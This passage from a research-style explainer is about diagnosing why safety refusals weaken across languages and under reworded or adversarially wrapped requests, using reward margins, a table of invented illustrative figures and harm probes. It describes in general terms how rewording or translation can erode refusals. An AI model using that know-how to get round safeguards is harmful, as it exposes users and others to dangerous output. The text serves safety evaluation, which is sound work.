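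How well a model recognizes harmful requests may also explain some of the differences between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction from one well-aligned language also controls refusals in others. But models' internal representations often separate harmful and harmless requests poorly when they are not in English, so a model that can refuse in those languages may not detect when it should.

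This account seems to fail for languages with the least training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that directions from strongly misaligned languages don't reliably control refusals in any language. In these languages, the model may lack both good recognition and a usable refusal mechanism.

### Rewording only the request

Researchers can separate some of these causes by keeping the refusal and the harmful answer exactly the same and changing only the request. They compute the safety margin under both wordings and subtract:

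change = margin with the reworded request − margin with the original request

The responses don't change, so the sensitivity of implicit rewards to response wording matters much less. Wu and colleagues used a similar design with explicit rewards. For part of their safety test, they put the requests inside known adversarial prompts and left both responses unchanged.

The test needs a control, because rewording can make refusals less likely for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, a request for a poem may lower the reward of any prose refusal. Researchers can reword a harmless request in the same way and measure how the margin between a refusal and a helpful answer changes. The figures below are invented.

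| Model | Safety margin, original request | Safety margin, reworded request | Change | Change on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| G | 3.5 | 0.3 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| H | 3.5 | 0.3 | −3.2 | −3.0 |

All three models have the same narrow margin on the reworded request. Model F has a weak safety preference under either wording. Model G has a strong one, but the new wording does not trigger it. In Model H, the rewording lowers the reward for refusing a harmless request almost as much as for refusing a harmful one, so the requested style probably outweighs the refusal.

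Model G may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it without moving toward a refusal. A harm probe on the reworded request can help distinguish these explanations, provided it passes the checks described earlier. If the harm signal disappears, the model has failed to detect the harm, whereas if it remains, the link to refusal is the more likely problem. Splitting the harmful answer's reward by token would also show whether the later parts receive less reward, as we would expect if the model starts to detect the harm partway through the answer.

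The same approach would clarify the results for other languages. Zhao and colleagues translated the request and both responses together, so a narrow gap in Swahili could mean that the model misunderstood the request or that it had difficulty with the Swahili responses. Researchers could translate only the request, keep both responses in English, and state in every version that the reply should be in English. If the gap stayed wide, the Swahili responses would be the likely cause of the earlier narrowing. If it shrank much more than it did for harmless requests, the model would probably be failing to recognise harm in Swahili or to act on it.
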